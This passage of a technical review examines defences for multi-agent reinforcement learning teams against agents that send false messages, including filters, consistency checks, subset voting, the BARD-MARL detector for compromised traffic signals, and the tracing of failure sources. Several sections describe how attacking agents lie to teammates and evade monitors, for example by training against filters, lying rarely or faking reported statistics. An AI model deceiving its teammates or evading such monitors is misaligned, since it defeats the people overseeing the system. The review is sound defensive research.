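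One test was a traffic game in which cars choose at each step whether to accelerate or brake. The easy version has one junction and up to five cars, and the hard version has four junctions and up to twenty. The success rates were these:

| Version | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Hard | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

The recovery in the hard version is uncertain, because the last two figures have margins of error of 7 and 8 points. The attack did more damage in a hunting game where two predators must strike the same prey at once. It cut the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalises failed catches, and the filter restored the return to near normal.

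Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train against it. The return in the hunting game fell again, by about 30% and 20%. To counter this, they train attackers and filters in turn, each against a mixture of the opponents so far. In every test, the resulting filters did better than filters trained against a single attacker, by 2% to 11% in the hunting game and StarCraft.

The reconstructor repairs a suspect message using only that message, so it can recover only what the message still contains. In these tests, the penalty for large changes encouraged the attacker to leave much of the original in place. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, object that an attacker can replace a message entirely, and that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't already know. They are right that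 no network could reliably restore a useful message after it has been entirely replaced.

### Comparing a message with what the neighbours see

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a method that requires no examples of attacks. It relies on nearby agents seeing overlapping parts of the world. For example, two drones above the same field should send reports that agree, but reports from drones far apart may differ.

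Each agent compresses its observation into a few features and sends a mean and a standard deviation for each. A Gaussian process describes which combinations of messages honest agents would send. It treats the features at different places as jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on the agents' relative positions. The receiver then weighs three explanations for each message:

- **Truth.** The message agrees with the other messages as well as the sender's position would predict.
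- **Plausible lie.** The message describes a scene that could exist but has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie.** The message could be anything, including a vector that no real scene would produce.

The receiver uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the sender is truthful, then multiplies the message's influence on its own decision by that probability.

A simplified case has one number per message and leaves out the implausible lie. Suppose the number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all scenes, and the receiver's own observation gives 1. At the neighbour's distance, the correlation is 0.9. An honest neighbour's message then has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the receiver starts out 90% sure that the neighbour is honest, it reaches these conclusions:

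| Message | Density if true | Density if a plausible lie | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.242 | 97% |
| −1 | 0.00007 | 0.242 | 0.3% |

The values 1 and −1 are equally common overall, so a check on the message alone could not tell them apart. If the neighbour is so far away that the correlation is 0, the two densities are equal for every message, so the probability stays at 90% whatever the neighbour sends.

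Mitchell and colleagues tested four kinds of bad sender. A faulty one has no aim. A naive one has learned to mislead but ignores the possibility of a filter, a cautious one keeps its messages within the normal range, and an omniscient one trains directly against the filter. Six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy was as follows:

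| Filter | No bad sender | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Each message checked alone | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Messages checked against each other | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

Comparing neighbours matters most against the better-informed attackers. The cautious attacker in the bottom row is the one that reduced the simpler filter to 54.0%, because each of its messages looks normal on its own.

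The team still lost 12.7 points against the omniscient attacker, about half of the 24.8 that an unprotected team lost against the naive one. Having to evade the filter limited the harm the attacker could do, as with the detectors that monitor actions.

The operator also has to set the maximum number of bad senders the filter allows for. With two bad senders among eight agents, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for one and 74.8% when it allowed for two. Setting the maximum too high reduced accuracy only slightly, from 76.8% to 75.1% when the filter allowed for three bad senders and there was one.

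In a second experiment, six robots had to cover a grid, and one of them lied to get more ground for itself. After 58 steps, an honest team had covered 71.9% of the area. A naive liar reduced this to 44.5%, about the same as a team without communication. The filter raised it to 64.9%. When the liar was trained to get past the filter, the filtered team covered 56.5%.

### Voting over subsets of messages

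In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) assume only that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false, and don't model honest messages. During training, the agent learns to act on k randomly chosen messages. Once deployed, it runs this policy on every subset of k messages and takes the action the policy produces most often.

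Suppose an agent has five neighbours, A to E, that E is lying, and that k is 2. The five messages form ten pairs, and four of them contain E: AE, BE, CE and DE. A random pair therefore contains the liar 40% of the time, and the other six pairs are honest. In the worst case, E can make all four of its pairs recommend whatever it likes:

| Votes of the six honest pairs | Votes of E's four pairs | Winner |
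|---|---|---|
| 6 left | 4 right | Left, by 6 to 4 |
| 3 left, 3 wait | 4 right | Right, with 4 votes |
| 4 left, 2 wait | 4 wait | Wait, by 6 to 4 |

Sun and colleagues prove that if the winning action in this example has more than four votes, at least one honest pair recommended it. The agent can check whether this guarantee applies at every step by counting the votes, provided it is right about the number of liars. When the honest pairs disagree too much, as in the second row, the guarantee fails and E can impose an action that no honest pair supports.

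The third row satisfies the condition, yet E still decided the outcome. Under the guarantee, E cannot introduce an action of its own, but it can choose among the actions that honest pairs recommend. If the condition holds at every step, the team's reward is at least the lowest that the policy could earn from honest subsets, which could be well below what the policy normally earns.

For continuous actions, the agent takes the median of the ten recommendations. Six of them are honest, so the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose honest messages suggest 40 or 50 miles per hour, where any speed in between is also safe. But the median can fail for the drone approaching a tree. If three honest pairs recommend −1 (pass on the left), three recommend 1 (pass on the right), and E's four pairs recommend 0, the median is 0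 and the drone hits the tree.

Larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to include a liar's message. With one liar among five neighbours, 20% of single messages, 40% of pairs and 60% of triples include the liar's message, so the guarantee for the median holds for pairs but not for triples. With two liars, seven of the ten pairs include a message from at least one of them, so the guarantee holds only for single messages.

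A large team may have too many subsets to run them all, so the agent can vote over a random sample instead. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. If the agent in the example draws three of the ten pairs, there is a 33% chance that at least two contain E, only slightly better than the 40% chance that a single drawn pair contains E.

Sun and colleagues tested pairs of messages in a team of nine agents collecting food and a team of ten managing stock, where the theory for the median allows for two liars. With one or two liars, even ones trained to minimise the victim's reward, that reward stayed close to its level without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate, and training them against attackers didn't help. The messages in both tasks had a fixed format, so these results are weak evidence about learned communication. Voting also worked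 in a smaller test with learned messages, in which nine agents identified handwritten digits from small patches.

### Information that only one agent has

Voting relies on honest senders knowing roughly the same things. If E is honest but is the only neighbour that can see an obstacle, the receiver cannot tell E from a sender that is lying. The six pairs without E's warning outvote the four that contain it.

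Yu and colleagues found that subset voting performed poorly in their three tasks even when all messages were genuine, because it kept agents from using information that only one sender had. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, added subset voting to an existing communication method and got success rates of 5.3% and 3.6% in two versions of a task called Hallway, also without an attack. Two other methods achieved at least 98% there. Song and colleagues attribute the low rates to the voting because every message is essential in Hallway, but the underlying communication method may also have contributed. The same combination did better on two StarCraft maps, achieving 48.9% and 77.8%.

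Song and colleagues also tested it with random noise in every channel. That breaks the assumption that most messages are intact, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those results. Mitchell and colleagues had found a similar drop in performance with a filter that takes the median of the neighbours' messages. The filter reduced the coverage of a team with no compromised robots from 71.9% to 50.9%, compared with 45.9% for a team without communication.

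Yu and colleagues have the receiver compare each message with its own observations and memory. A robot that has already searched a spot and found nothing can discount a message that places the target there. A network gives each message a reliability score between 0 and 1, which scales the message's influence on the receiver's decision. For training, a message counts as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would have chosen without an attack, so a false but harmless message can still count as reliable.

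This method performed best overall in the three tasks, ahead of subset voting and adversarial training, under four kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information. The same difficulty appeared in the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0, because the receiver has less to check a message against when more of its information is new.

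A different format can make messages easier to inspect. Song and colleagues build each message from fixed random vectors that stand for objects, attributes and values, and the receiver can take the message apart to read, for instance, an object's position. In Hallway, the method's success rate fell from 100% to between 90% and 93% under the strongest one-step attack, but on one StarCraft map it fell from 79.0% to 25.1%. The format protects mainly against corruption in transit, since a compromised sender could still put a false position into a correctly built message.

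### From a suspect message to a suspect sender

Xue's and Mitchell's filters can identify a lying sender if the receiver knows where each message came from. Xue's detector flags individual messages, and Mitchell's filter gives each neighbour a probability of being truthful. Yu's reliability score also applies to individual messages, but it measures their usefulness, so a low score is weaker evidence of an attack. Subset voting limits the harm from false messages, but an agent may resist a lying neighbour for a whole episode without learning which one it is.

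Sun and colleagues propose an extension that identifies compromised senders. The agent works out which action it would take based on each message alone and measures how far that action is from the median. In a test with eight senders, two of them compromised, the compromised senders had the largest average distances over twenty episodes. Removing a compromised sender also lets the agent use larger subsets of messages. With 30 agents, three of them compromised, the largest safe subset has five messages, and removing one compromised agent increases this to eight.

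Averaging over time should also help to clear honest agents, which disagree with the others only when they have observed something unusual. Mitchell's filter evaluates each time step separately, so a natural addition would be a running sum of its suspicion scores for each neighbour, like the CUSUM alarm for actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using past messages and checking whether a neighbour's actions fit the observations it reports. The second check could expose an attacker who alters an agent's messages but not its actions. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) combines evidence from agents' behaviour with trust signals from a learned communication graph.

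An attacker can make such averages less useful by lying rarely. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studied an attacker with full knowledge of the policies. The attacker calculates how strongly a victim's decision would react to a small change in each message, then alters only the most influential messages at the most sensitive moments. In almost every scenario, choosing messages this way did about as much harm as choosing them at random, or more. The complete attack was the most damaging in only half of the thirty scenarios, and in those it beat earlier methods by 42% on average.

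Such an attacker could wait to attack subset voting until honest pairs disagree, because the guarantee fails then. A defender who has the policies can make the same calculation and could require stronger evidence of honesty for the few messages that would change a decision.

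## Ranking suspect traffic signals in a city grid

The message filters check one message or one sender at a time, while the team is still acting. Murimi's BARD-MARL, a preprint of June 2026, ranks all the agents from most to least suspicious after a run, using data from the whole run. The agents are traffic signals in a simulated city, one per junction, and some of them are Byzantine, meaning that a fault or an attacker can make them do anything. Traffic signals are a realistic target. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies a roadside attacker who sends false vehicle reports to a learned signal without needing access to its controller.

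A junction may be jammed because its own signal is compromised, or because the next junction is sending it too many cars. Congestion alone doesn't show which signal is compromised. BARD-MARL uses two other kinds of evidence: the pattern of each signal's decisions and how much it uses information from its neighbours.

### Signals that choose whom to consult

The signals run BayesG, a communication method that Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025) introduced in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each signal observes the vehicle count, queues and waiting times on its incoming lanes, then either keeps its current phase (the set of directions that have green) or switches to another. On Duan and colleagues' grid of 25 junctions, each signal makes this choice every 5 seconds for an hour, or 720 times.

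Before each choice, the signal computes a probability q for each neighbouring junction and uses that junction's information with probability q. Training pulls these probabilities towards a low default value, the prior, so a signal learns to use a neighbour's information only when this improves traffic. Duan and colleagues found that when congestion built up in one part of the grid, junctions feeding that area raised their communication probabilities, which helped to regulate the inflow.

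Murimi took a trained BayesG policy and compromised 10%, 20% or 30% of the signals in one of four ways:

- **Fixed action.** The signal always shows the same phase.
- **Coordinated.** Several compromised signals all aim for the same phase.
- **Observation flip.** The attacker inverts the queue information, so an empty road looks full.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds Gaussian noise to the sensor readings.

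### The shape of a signal's decisions

BARD-MARL sorts the observations of all signals into eight clusters, each a rough type of traffic situation. It then draws a graph of each signal's behaviour. Each node pairs a situation with an action, such as "long queue from the north, green for the north". An edge leads from each pair to the one that followed it, weighted by how often this happened. With four phases, a healthy signal could have up to 32 nodes, while a signal stuck on one phase has at most eight.

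The detector reduces the graph to a list of numbers, such as the number of nodes and edges and the average number of edges per node. One of them is the transition entropy,

H = −Σ w log w,

where the sum runs over the edges and w is an edge's weight. Suppose a healthy signal makes eight different transitions equally often. Its entropy is log 8, or 2.08. Suppose a stuck signal stays in one situation for 90% of its transitions, and moves out of it and back into it for 5% each. Its entropy is only 0.39.

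Other features come from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, where A holds the edge weights, averaged over the two directions, and D holds each node's total weight on its diagonal. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the detector uses the next five. The first of these is close to 0 when the graph has two parts with little movement between them, as it might for a signal with one routine for rush hour and another for quiet periods. BARD-MARL adds six simpler statistics: the mean and standard deviation of the signal's rewards and of its observations, the entropy of its actions, and the frequency of its most common action.

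None of the graph features depends on which action the signal takes in which situation. Suppose an attacker swaps two phases, so that the signal gives green to the empty road whenever it should give green to the full one. For the same sequence of situations, the graph keeps the same shape, so its entropy and eigenvalues don't change. The detector could catch this attack only indirectly, through the queues it causes.

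### Departures from a sparse prior

The second kind of evidence is the KL divergence between a signal's communication probabilities and the prior, which is 0.2 for every neighbour. Murimi's score for signal i is

kᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ [ q log(q/0.2) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.8) ],

where T is the number of steps, j runs over i's neighbours, and q is the probability that i uses j's information at step t. If q is 0.6, the term in brackets is

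0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382.

Other probabilities give these values:

| Probability of consulting the neighbour | KL term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 |
| 0.6 | 0.382 |
| 0.9 | 1.146 |

The detector also records the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities.

Murimi describes the KL score as a measure of uncertainty, but it is highest for a signal that is certain to consult its neighbours. The prior is also the wrong reference point for detecting attacks. It is a default that training is meant to override wherever communication helps, so a healthy signal in a busy place can have a high score. Comparing each signal with its own record from clean runs would be more natural.

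A junction's score also depends on its position in the grid, because the formula sums the terms for all neighbours without dividing by how many there are. If every probability is 0.6 and neither junction is compromised, a corner junction with two neighbours scores 0.76 and an interior junction with four scores 1.53.

An attacker might also be able to fake this evidence. If the monitor relies on the probabilities each signal reports, a compromised signal could report 0.2 for every neighbour and get a perfect score of 0.

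### How random cuts isolate an outlier

BARD-MARL has no examples of compromised signals and doesn't need recordings of a healthy grid. It compares the signals with one another within a single run, using Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a feature at random, then choose a random value between the lowest and highest that any signal has on it.
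2. Split the signals into those below and those above that value.
3. Split each group again in the same way, until every signal is alone.
4. Count the splits it took to isolate each signal.
5. Repeat with many random trees and average the counts.

An outlier takes few splits to isolate. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives the usual suspicion score as 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a point. For n points, c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n.

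With a single feature, nobody needs to grow the trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, proved an exact formula for the average count. Each gap between neighbouring points adds its length divided by the distance from the point in question to the gap's far end. Suppose the feature is the frequency of the most common action, and one of five signals is stuck:

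| Frequency of most common action | Average splits | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.34 | 3.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.38 | 3.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.42 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The gap next to the stuck signal contributes 1 and the three small gaps contribute about 0.06 each, so the first random cut nearly always isolates that signal.

A group of similar attackers is harder to isolate than a single one, an effect known as masking. If two more signals are stuck, at 0.98 and 0.99, the average number of splits needed to isolate the signal at 1.00 rises to 2.65, almost level with the 2.69 of the honest signal at 0.30. The signal at 0.99 takes 3.17 splits, so it looks less suspicious than the honest one. Szalai and Horváth note that building each tree from a small random sample reduces masking, but a grid of 25 junctions has few signals to sample from.

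Zheng and colleagues show that Isolation Forest is also less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data than a method based on distances to the nearest neighbours. A signal whose behaviour is moderate but wrong for its location could therefore go undetected.

Murimi combines the two kinds of evidence in two ways. V1 runs the forest on the policy-graph features, rescales its output and the KL score to between 0 and 1, and averages them. V2 puts all the features into a single forest. An Isolation Forest chooses its features at random and gets no feedback on whether a split helped, which casts doubt on Murimi's suggestion that V2 can learn which evidence is most useful for a given attack. The communication evidence supplies only three of V2's roughly 22 features, so about one split in seven would use it.

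### Results on 25 and 100 junctions

The AUC here compares compromised with honest signals in the same run, instead of attacked with clean episodes. These are averages over the three shares of compromised signals, with the figure for 25 junctions first and the figure for 100 second:

| Method | Observation flip | Random noise | Fixed action | Coordinated | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.752 / 0.388 | 0.530 / 0.411 | 0.364 / 0.742 | 0.392 / 0.721 | 0.510 / 0.566 |
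| V2 | 0.636 / 0.571 | 0.488 / 0.541 | 0.592 / 0.905 | 0.607 / 0.889 | 0.581 / 0.727 |
| Policy graph only | 0.589 / 0.503 | 0.541 / 0.524 | 0.584 / 0.895 | 0.602 / 0.880 | 0.579 / 0.701 |
| Communication only | 0.719 / 0.331 | 0.538 / 0.348 | 0.289 / 0.340 | 0.324 / 0.341 | 0.467 / 0.340 |
| Observation statistics | 0.620 / 0.628 | 0.511 / 0.607 | 0.337 / 0.705 | 0.380 / 0.713 | 0.462 / 0.663 |
| Message consistency | 0.736 / – | – / – | 0.551 / – | 0.608 / – | 0.632 / – |

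The paper's headline figure is an AUC of 0.982, which V2 reached on the larger grid with 10% of signals compromised, for both fixed and coordinated actions. Ten compromised and 90 honest signals form 900 pairs, and V2 ranked the compromised signal as more suspect in about 884 of them. Its lists of suspects were less impressive, with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.78 in these two conditions. F1 combines precision and recall, and it equals the share of correct names when the detector names ten signals and ten are compromised. Each list of ten suspects therefore contained two or three honest signals on average.

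These were the best conditions. Over all twelve combinations of attack and share, V2 averaged 0.727 on the larger grid and 0.581 on the smaller one; guessing gives about 0.5. Murimi doesn't explain why the larger grid was so much easier, but having more honest signals may make the outliers stand out more.

Another highlighted result, the policy graph's AUC of 0.917 against coordinated signals on the smaller grid, is for 10% of signals compromised, which is only two or three junctions. The average across the 10%, 20% and 30% shares is 0.602, so the AUCs at 20% and 30% must average about 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Masking is a plausible cause, because more signals were behaving alike, but it can't fully explain the drop, since V2 still averaged about 0.84 at those shares on the larger grid.

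Murimi concludes that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. The best support comes from the observation flip on the smaller grid, where V1 scored 0.752, compared with 0.589 for the policy graph and 0.719 for the communication evidence. The support is weak elsewhere. Adding the communication features to the policy graph raised the mean AUC by 0.002 on the smaller grid and 0.026 on the larger one. V1 averaged 0.566 on the larger grid, well below the policy graph alone (0.701).

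Much simpler checks sometimes did better. On the larger grid, measuring how far a signal's observations lie from the average was the best method against observation flips and random noise, which makes sense because both attacks corrupt the observations directly. On the smaller grid, a message-consistency check averaged 0.632 over the three attacks for which Murimi reports it, compared with 0.612 for V2 over the same three. Murimi reports no result for this check on the larger grid, so V2's best figures can't be compared with those of its strongest competitor.

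Ranking signals by their reward gave exactly 0.500 in every condition. Tied scores would produce this number, so the monitor may have recorded the same reward for every signal. In Duan and colleagues' version, each junction has its own reward, based on the vehicles stopped there. If Murimi's signals all shared one reward, the test does not show whether local rewards help identify suspect signals, and two of the policy-graph features were useless.

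### Rankings worse than chance

An AUC below 0.5 means the method tends to rank honest agents as more suspicious than compromised ones. The communication evidence had an AUC of 0.340 on the larger grid, so it ranked the compromised signal above the honest one in only about a third of pairs. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.660, better than V1 and nearly as good as the observation statistics.

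An operator can't rely on reversing the ranking without knowing the type of attack. On the smaller grid, reversal would raise the AUC for fixed actions from 0.289 to 0.711 but lower it for observation flips from 0.719 to 0.281. If the direction is chosen after seeing which signals were compromised, a higher AUC is weak evidence until the same direction works on new runs.

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Murimi suggests that coordinated attackers may act so consistently that they look less uncertain than isolated faults. Another possible explanation is the location of the compromised junctions. On the larger grid, the four attacks gave almost the same AUC, between 0.331 and 0.348, although they work very differently. If the same junctions were compromised each time, and signals there normally consult their neighbours less, any attack would give a low AUC.

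Random flagging scored the same across all four attacks (0.523 on the smaller grid and 0.497 on the larger), which would fit the same junctions being chosen each time but doesn't prove it. Recomputing the AUC on a clean run, with the same junctions labelled as compromised but not attacked, could settle the question. If the AUC is still about 0.34, the score is measuring location.

### A ranking with the answer's length supplied

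BARD-MARL doesn't determine whether an attack is under way. In the experiments, Murimi gave the detector the true share of compromised signals, and it flagged that many from the top of its ranking. The F1 figures therefore depend on the supplied share, though the AUC doesn't. An operator who wrongly assumed a share of 10% would get ten suspects from a grid of 100 uncompromised signals. Murimi ran the grid without an attack only as a reference for traffic performance, and left the choice of a threshold to future work.

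The detector also needs a complete run before it can rank the signals, and a central monitor with access to every signal's observations, actions and communication probabilities. A city's traffic department might have such a monitor, but the experiments don't test how short a run can be, so it's unclear whether the department could act in time.

None of the attackers tried to avoid detection. A stuck signal produces an unusually small graph, but an attacker who knew the features could switch phases as often as neighbouring signals do and still give green to the wrong roads. The results for less conspicuous attacks are not encouraging, since no method scored above 0.541 against random noise on the smaller grid.

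All the experiments use regular grids and one communication method, and Murimi acknowledges that the features may not transfer to other tasks. They may not transfer to an ordinary city either, where an uncompromised signal could be an outlier just because its junction is unusual. Duan and colleagues' Manhattan maps, for example, contain junctions with different sensors and sets of phases.

### Cutting off the suspects

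Murimi also tested a response that needs no retraining. Once the detector flags a signal, the policy sets that signal's entries in the communication matrix to zero, so its neighbours stop using its information and it stops using theirs. With 10% of signals compromised, this helped in some conditions but didn't meet the preset success criteria across all of them. In one condition with random noise, it did statistically significant harm. Murimi therefore reports the results only as preliminary evidence and doesn't claim that the method can repair an attacked grid.

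The paper doesn't explain the harm, but poor detection may have contributed. The rankings for random noise were close to chance, so many of the disconnected signals were probably uncompromised, and their neighbours had learned to use their reports.

Better detection might not be enough, because a stuck signal does most of its damage by holding cars back or releasing them at the wrong times, which continues even if neighbouring signals ignore its messages. Cutting communication could even deprive those neighbours of accurate information about the growing queue. Switching the suspect junction to a fixed timer would address the cause more directly, but Murimi didn't test this.

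## Finding the first compromised agent when failures spread

Replacing a suspect agent helps only if it is the compromised one, and the first agent to set off an alarm may be healthy but reacting to another agent's failure. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give an example from Simple Spread, a game in which agents share a reward for staying close to a set of landmarks. An attacker disturbs one of the five agents, agent 3, from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm comes at step 7, for agent 1. Agents 0 and 2 show smaller disturbances, and agent 3 shows little sign of trouble.

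Shefin and colleagues use a two-stage method to look for the agent where a failure began. The first stage checks each agent separately and treats the one with the earliest alarm as the initial suspect. The second works backwards from that suspect to the source, using value functions that estimate the team's future reward. The analysis runs after the failure, on a recording of the episode.

### Probing each policy with a small change

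Stage one measures how firmly a policy holds to its choice. Let a* be the action that the policy rates highest for the observation o, and let

J(o) = −log π(a*|o).

J is 0 when the policy is certain of a* and grows as it becomes less certain. The monitor keeps a* fixed, adds a small change η to the observation, and compares the new J with the value a straight line would predict:

remainder = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o)·η ].

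The remainder is 0 if J is a straight line, and otherwise depends mainly on how sharply J curves in the direction of the probe.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two landmarks and observes one number, o, which measures how much closer the left one is. Its policy goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4o)). The probe lowers o by 0.2:

| | Left landmark much closer (o = 1) | Nearly a tie (o = 0.1) |
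|---|---|---|
| Probability of going left | 98% | 60% |
| J before the probe | 0.018 | 0.513 |
| Slope of J | −0.072 | −1.605 |
| Straight-line prediction | 0.033 | 0.834 |
| J after the probe | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| Remainder | 0.007 | 0.079 |

The remainder is more than ten times as large near the tie, where a small change in the observation can reverse the decision. The monitor learns the usual size of each agent's remainder from recordings of healthy play and flags an agent when its remainder is well above that.

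The test is adapted from one in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) for single agents playing Atari games on falsified screens. It needs only one gradient and two policy evaluations per observation. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 69% to 100% of the falsified screens, depending on the game and the attack. It detected 38% to 85% when the attacker knew the test and had tuned the attack to evade it.

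Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would be too high for finding the source. Checking five agents at each of 25 steps makes 125 checks, and if these were independent, 72% of clean episodes would contain a false alarm. Since stage one selects whichever agent crosses its threshold first, one early false alarm is enough to make it select the wrong agent.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also have a theory of why the test works. An attacker searches near the real screen for a false one that makes a wrong action look right, and this search tends to end where J has less downward curvature than on ordinary screens. But Shefin and colleagues use a worst-action attack, which replaces the agent's actions with harmful ones and involves no search for a misleading observation. The healthy agents see a teammate in an unusual place. Their remainders may well be unusual there too, but the theory doesn't predict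 this.

The result also depends on the length of the probe. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen divide this length by the size of the gradient, which makes the probe longer where J is flat. In the landmark example, a very small probe scaled this way would give the confident agent a remainder about 37 times as large as the undecided one's, which would reverse the result in the table.

Shefin and colleagues attribute late alarms at the source to amplification, where a small deviation upstream can cause a large disturbance in a more sensitive teammate. The alarms may also be late simply because stage one examines how a policy responds to its observations and ignores the action the agent took. A hijacked agent's remainder therefore changes only after its bad actions have brought it into an unfamiliar situation.

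### Which teammate's actions were being amplified

Stage two uses critics, networks that estimate an agent's future reward from the state and the actions of the whole team. MADDPG, one of the two training algorithms in the experiments, already trains a critic for each agent. The other, HATRPO, learns only the value of a state, so Shefin and colleagues fit an extra critic to recorded play after training.

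For agent i, the cost is the critic's estimate with its sign reversed, Lᵢ = −Qᵢ. The monitor computes two derivatives of this cost with respect to teammate j's action, and combines them:

- g = ∂Lᵢ/∂aⱼ, and its length G, which measures how strongly a small change in j's action affects i's expected cost.
- H = ∂²Lᵢ/∂aⱼ², which measures how that effect changes as the action moves further.
- D = gᵀHg, which is positive if the effect grows along the steepest direction and negative if it shrinks.

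Suppose j's action is a single number, currently 1, and compare two possible cost curves with the same slope at that point:

| Cost to agent i | g | H | D | Added cost if the action rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 4√a | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0.90 |

The slope alone predicts an added cost of 1.00 in both cases. However, the first curve amplifies the deviation and the second damps it, and stage two counts only steps that amplify the deviation.

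### Working backwards from the alarm

To find out who disturbed suspect i, the monitor gives each teammate j the score

Iⱼ→ᵢ = Σ w(t) × [1 if D > 0, otherwise 0] × |remainder of j at t − j's usual remainder|.

The sum covers a short window ending at the alarm, and the weight w(t) is larger for recent steps. A teammate scores highly if it was disturbed while the suspect was in a state that amplified the teammate's actions.

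These invented figures show how the score could lead from agent 1 to agent 3. The weights for steps 5, 6 and 7 are 0.64, 0.8 and 1:

| Teammate | Deviation from usual remainder at steps 5, 6, 7 | Steps with D > 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 5, 6, 7 | 1.40 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Agent 0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 5, 6 | 0.38 |

Agent 3 has the highest score, so it becomes the new suspect, and the monitor repeats the calculation to find which agent disturbed agent 3. It stops when every remaining score is negligible or when the highest-scoring candidate is already in the chain. Here the chain would end at agent 3. If the monitor ignored the sign of D, agent 2 would score 1.59 and become the suspect instead.

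The score still depends on the source's own remainder, which stayed low for agent 3 in the real episode. It also leaves out G, so a teammate with barely noticeable influence can count as much as one with large influence. The algorithm keeps the same time window as it moves up the chain, so it doesn't check that each agent was disturbed before the one it supposedly affected.

The condition D > 0 may also exclude less than intended. If a healthy teammate normally takes the action that is best for the team, the cost curves upwards in every direction from its minimum at that action. Small deviations by any teammate would then have a positive D, whether or not that teammate was the source of the failure.

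### Drawing the spread as a graph

Shefin and colleagues present the result as a "contagion graph", in which each node is an agent and each arrow points from a likely cause to an agent it affected. Each arrow has an influence score, based on G, and a critical rate, the percentage of steps on which the influence was both strong and amplified. Suppose G was 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 over three steps, D was positive throughout, and the threshold for a strong influence was 0.5. The average influence is then 0.8 and the critical rate is 67%.

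Each node also shows how long its agent's policy stayed unstable. To choose the arrows, the monitor ranks the possible causes of each failure by the sum of D times G over the steps where D is positive. It keeps the top candidate and any other that reaches a set fraction of the top score, such as half, so one failure can have several incoming arrows.

Under the formal definition, an arrow can start only at an agent that raised an alarm before the affected agent did, which would exclude agent 3 in the opening example. The published graphs instead use influence measured over the last five steps before the affected agent's alarm, so they can include agent 3. In the graph for that episode, agents 3, 2 and 0 all contribute to agent 1's failure, and tracing the failure back identifies agent 3 as the source.

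### How often it named the right agent

The experiments used Simple Spread with three and five agents, and a StarCraft battle (SMAC) of three units against three. The correction rate is the share of cases with a first alarm at a downstream agent in which stage two found the real source:

| Setting | Algorithm | Stage one | Correction rate | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
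| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| SMAC | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| SMAC | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Most of the correct results come from the first stage. The second stage adds between 0.3 and 4.7 percentage points, and with five agents it corrects fewer than half of the cases it is meant to fix. The paper's text reports better results than its table. The text gives correction rates of up to 76.9% for SMAC, but the table has no rate above 70.8%. For MADDPG, the text gives gains of 4.7 to 8.2 points, but the table implies 2.9 to 4.7.

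The SMAC result for MADDPG also leaves some errors unexplained. Stage one was wrong in 16% of cases. If every error had been a first alarm at a downstream agent, correcting 70.8% of them would have raised the accuracy to 95.3%, but the reported accuracy is 88.2%. Either many of the errors were of another kind, such as no alarm at all, or stage two sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

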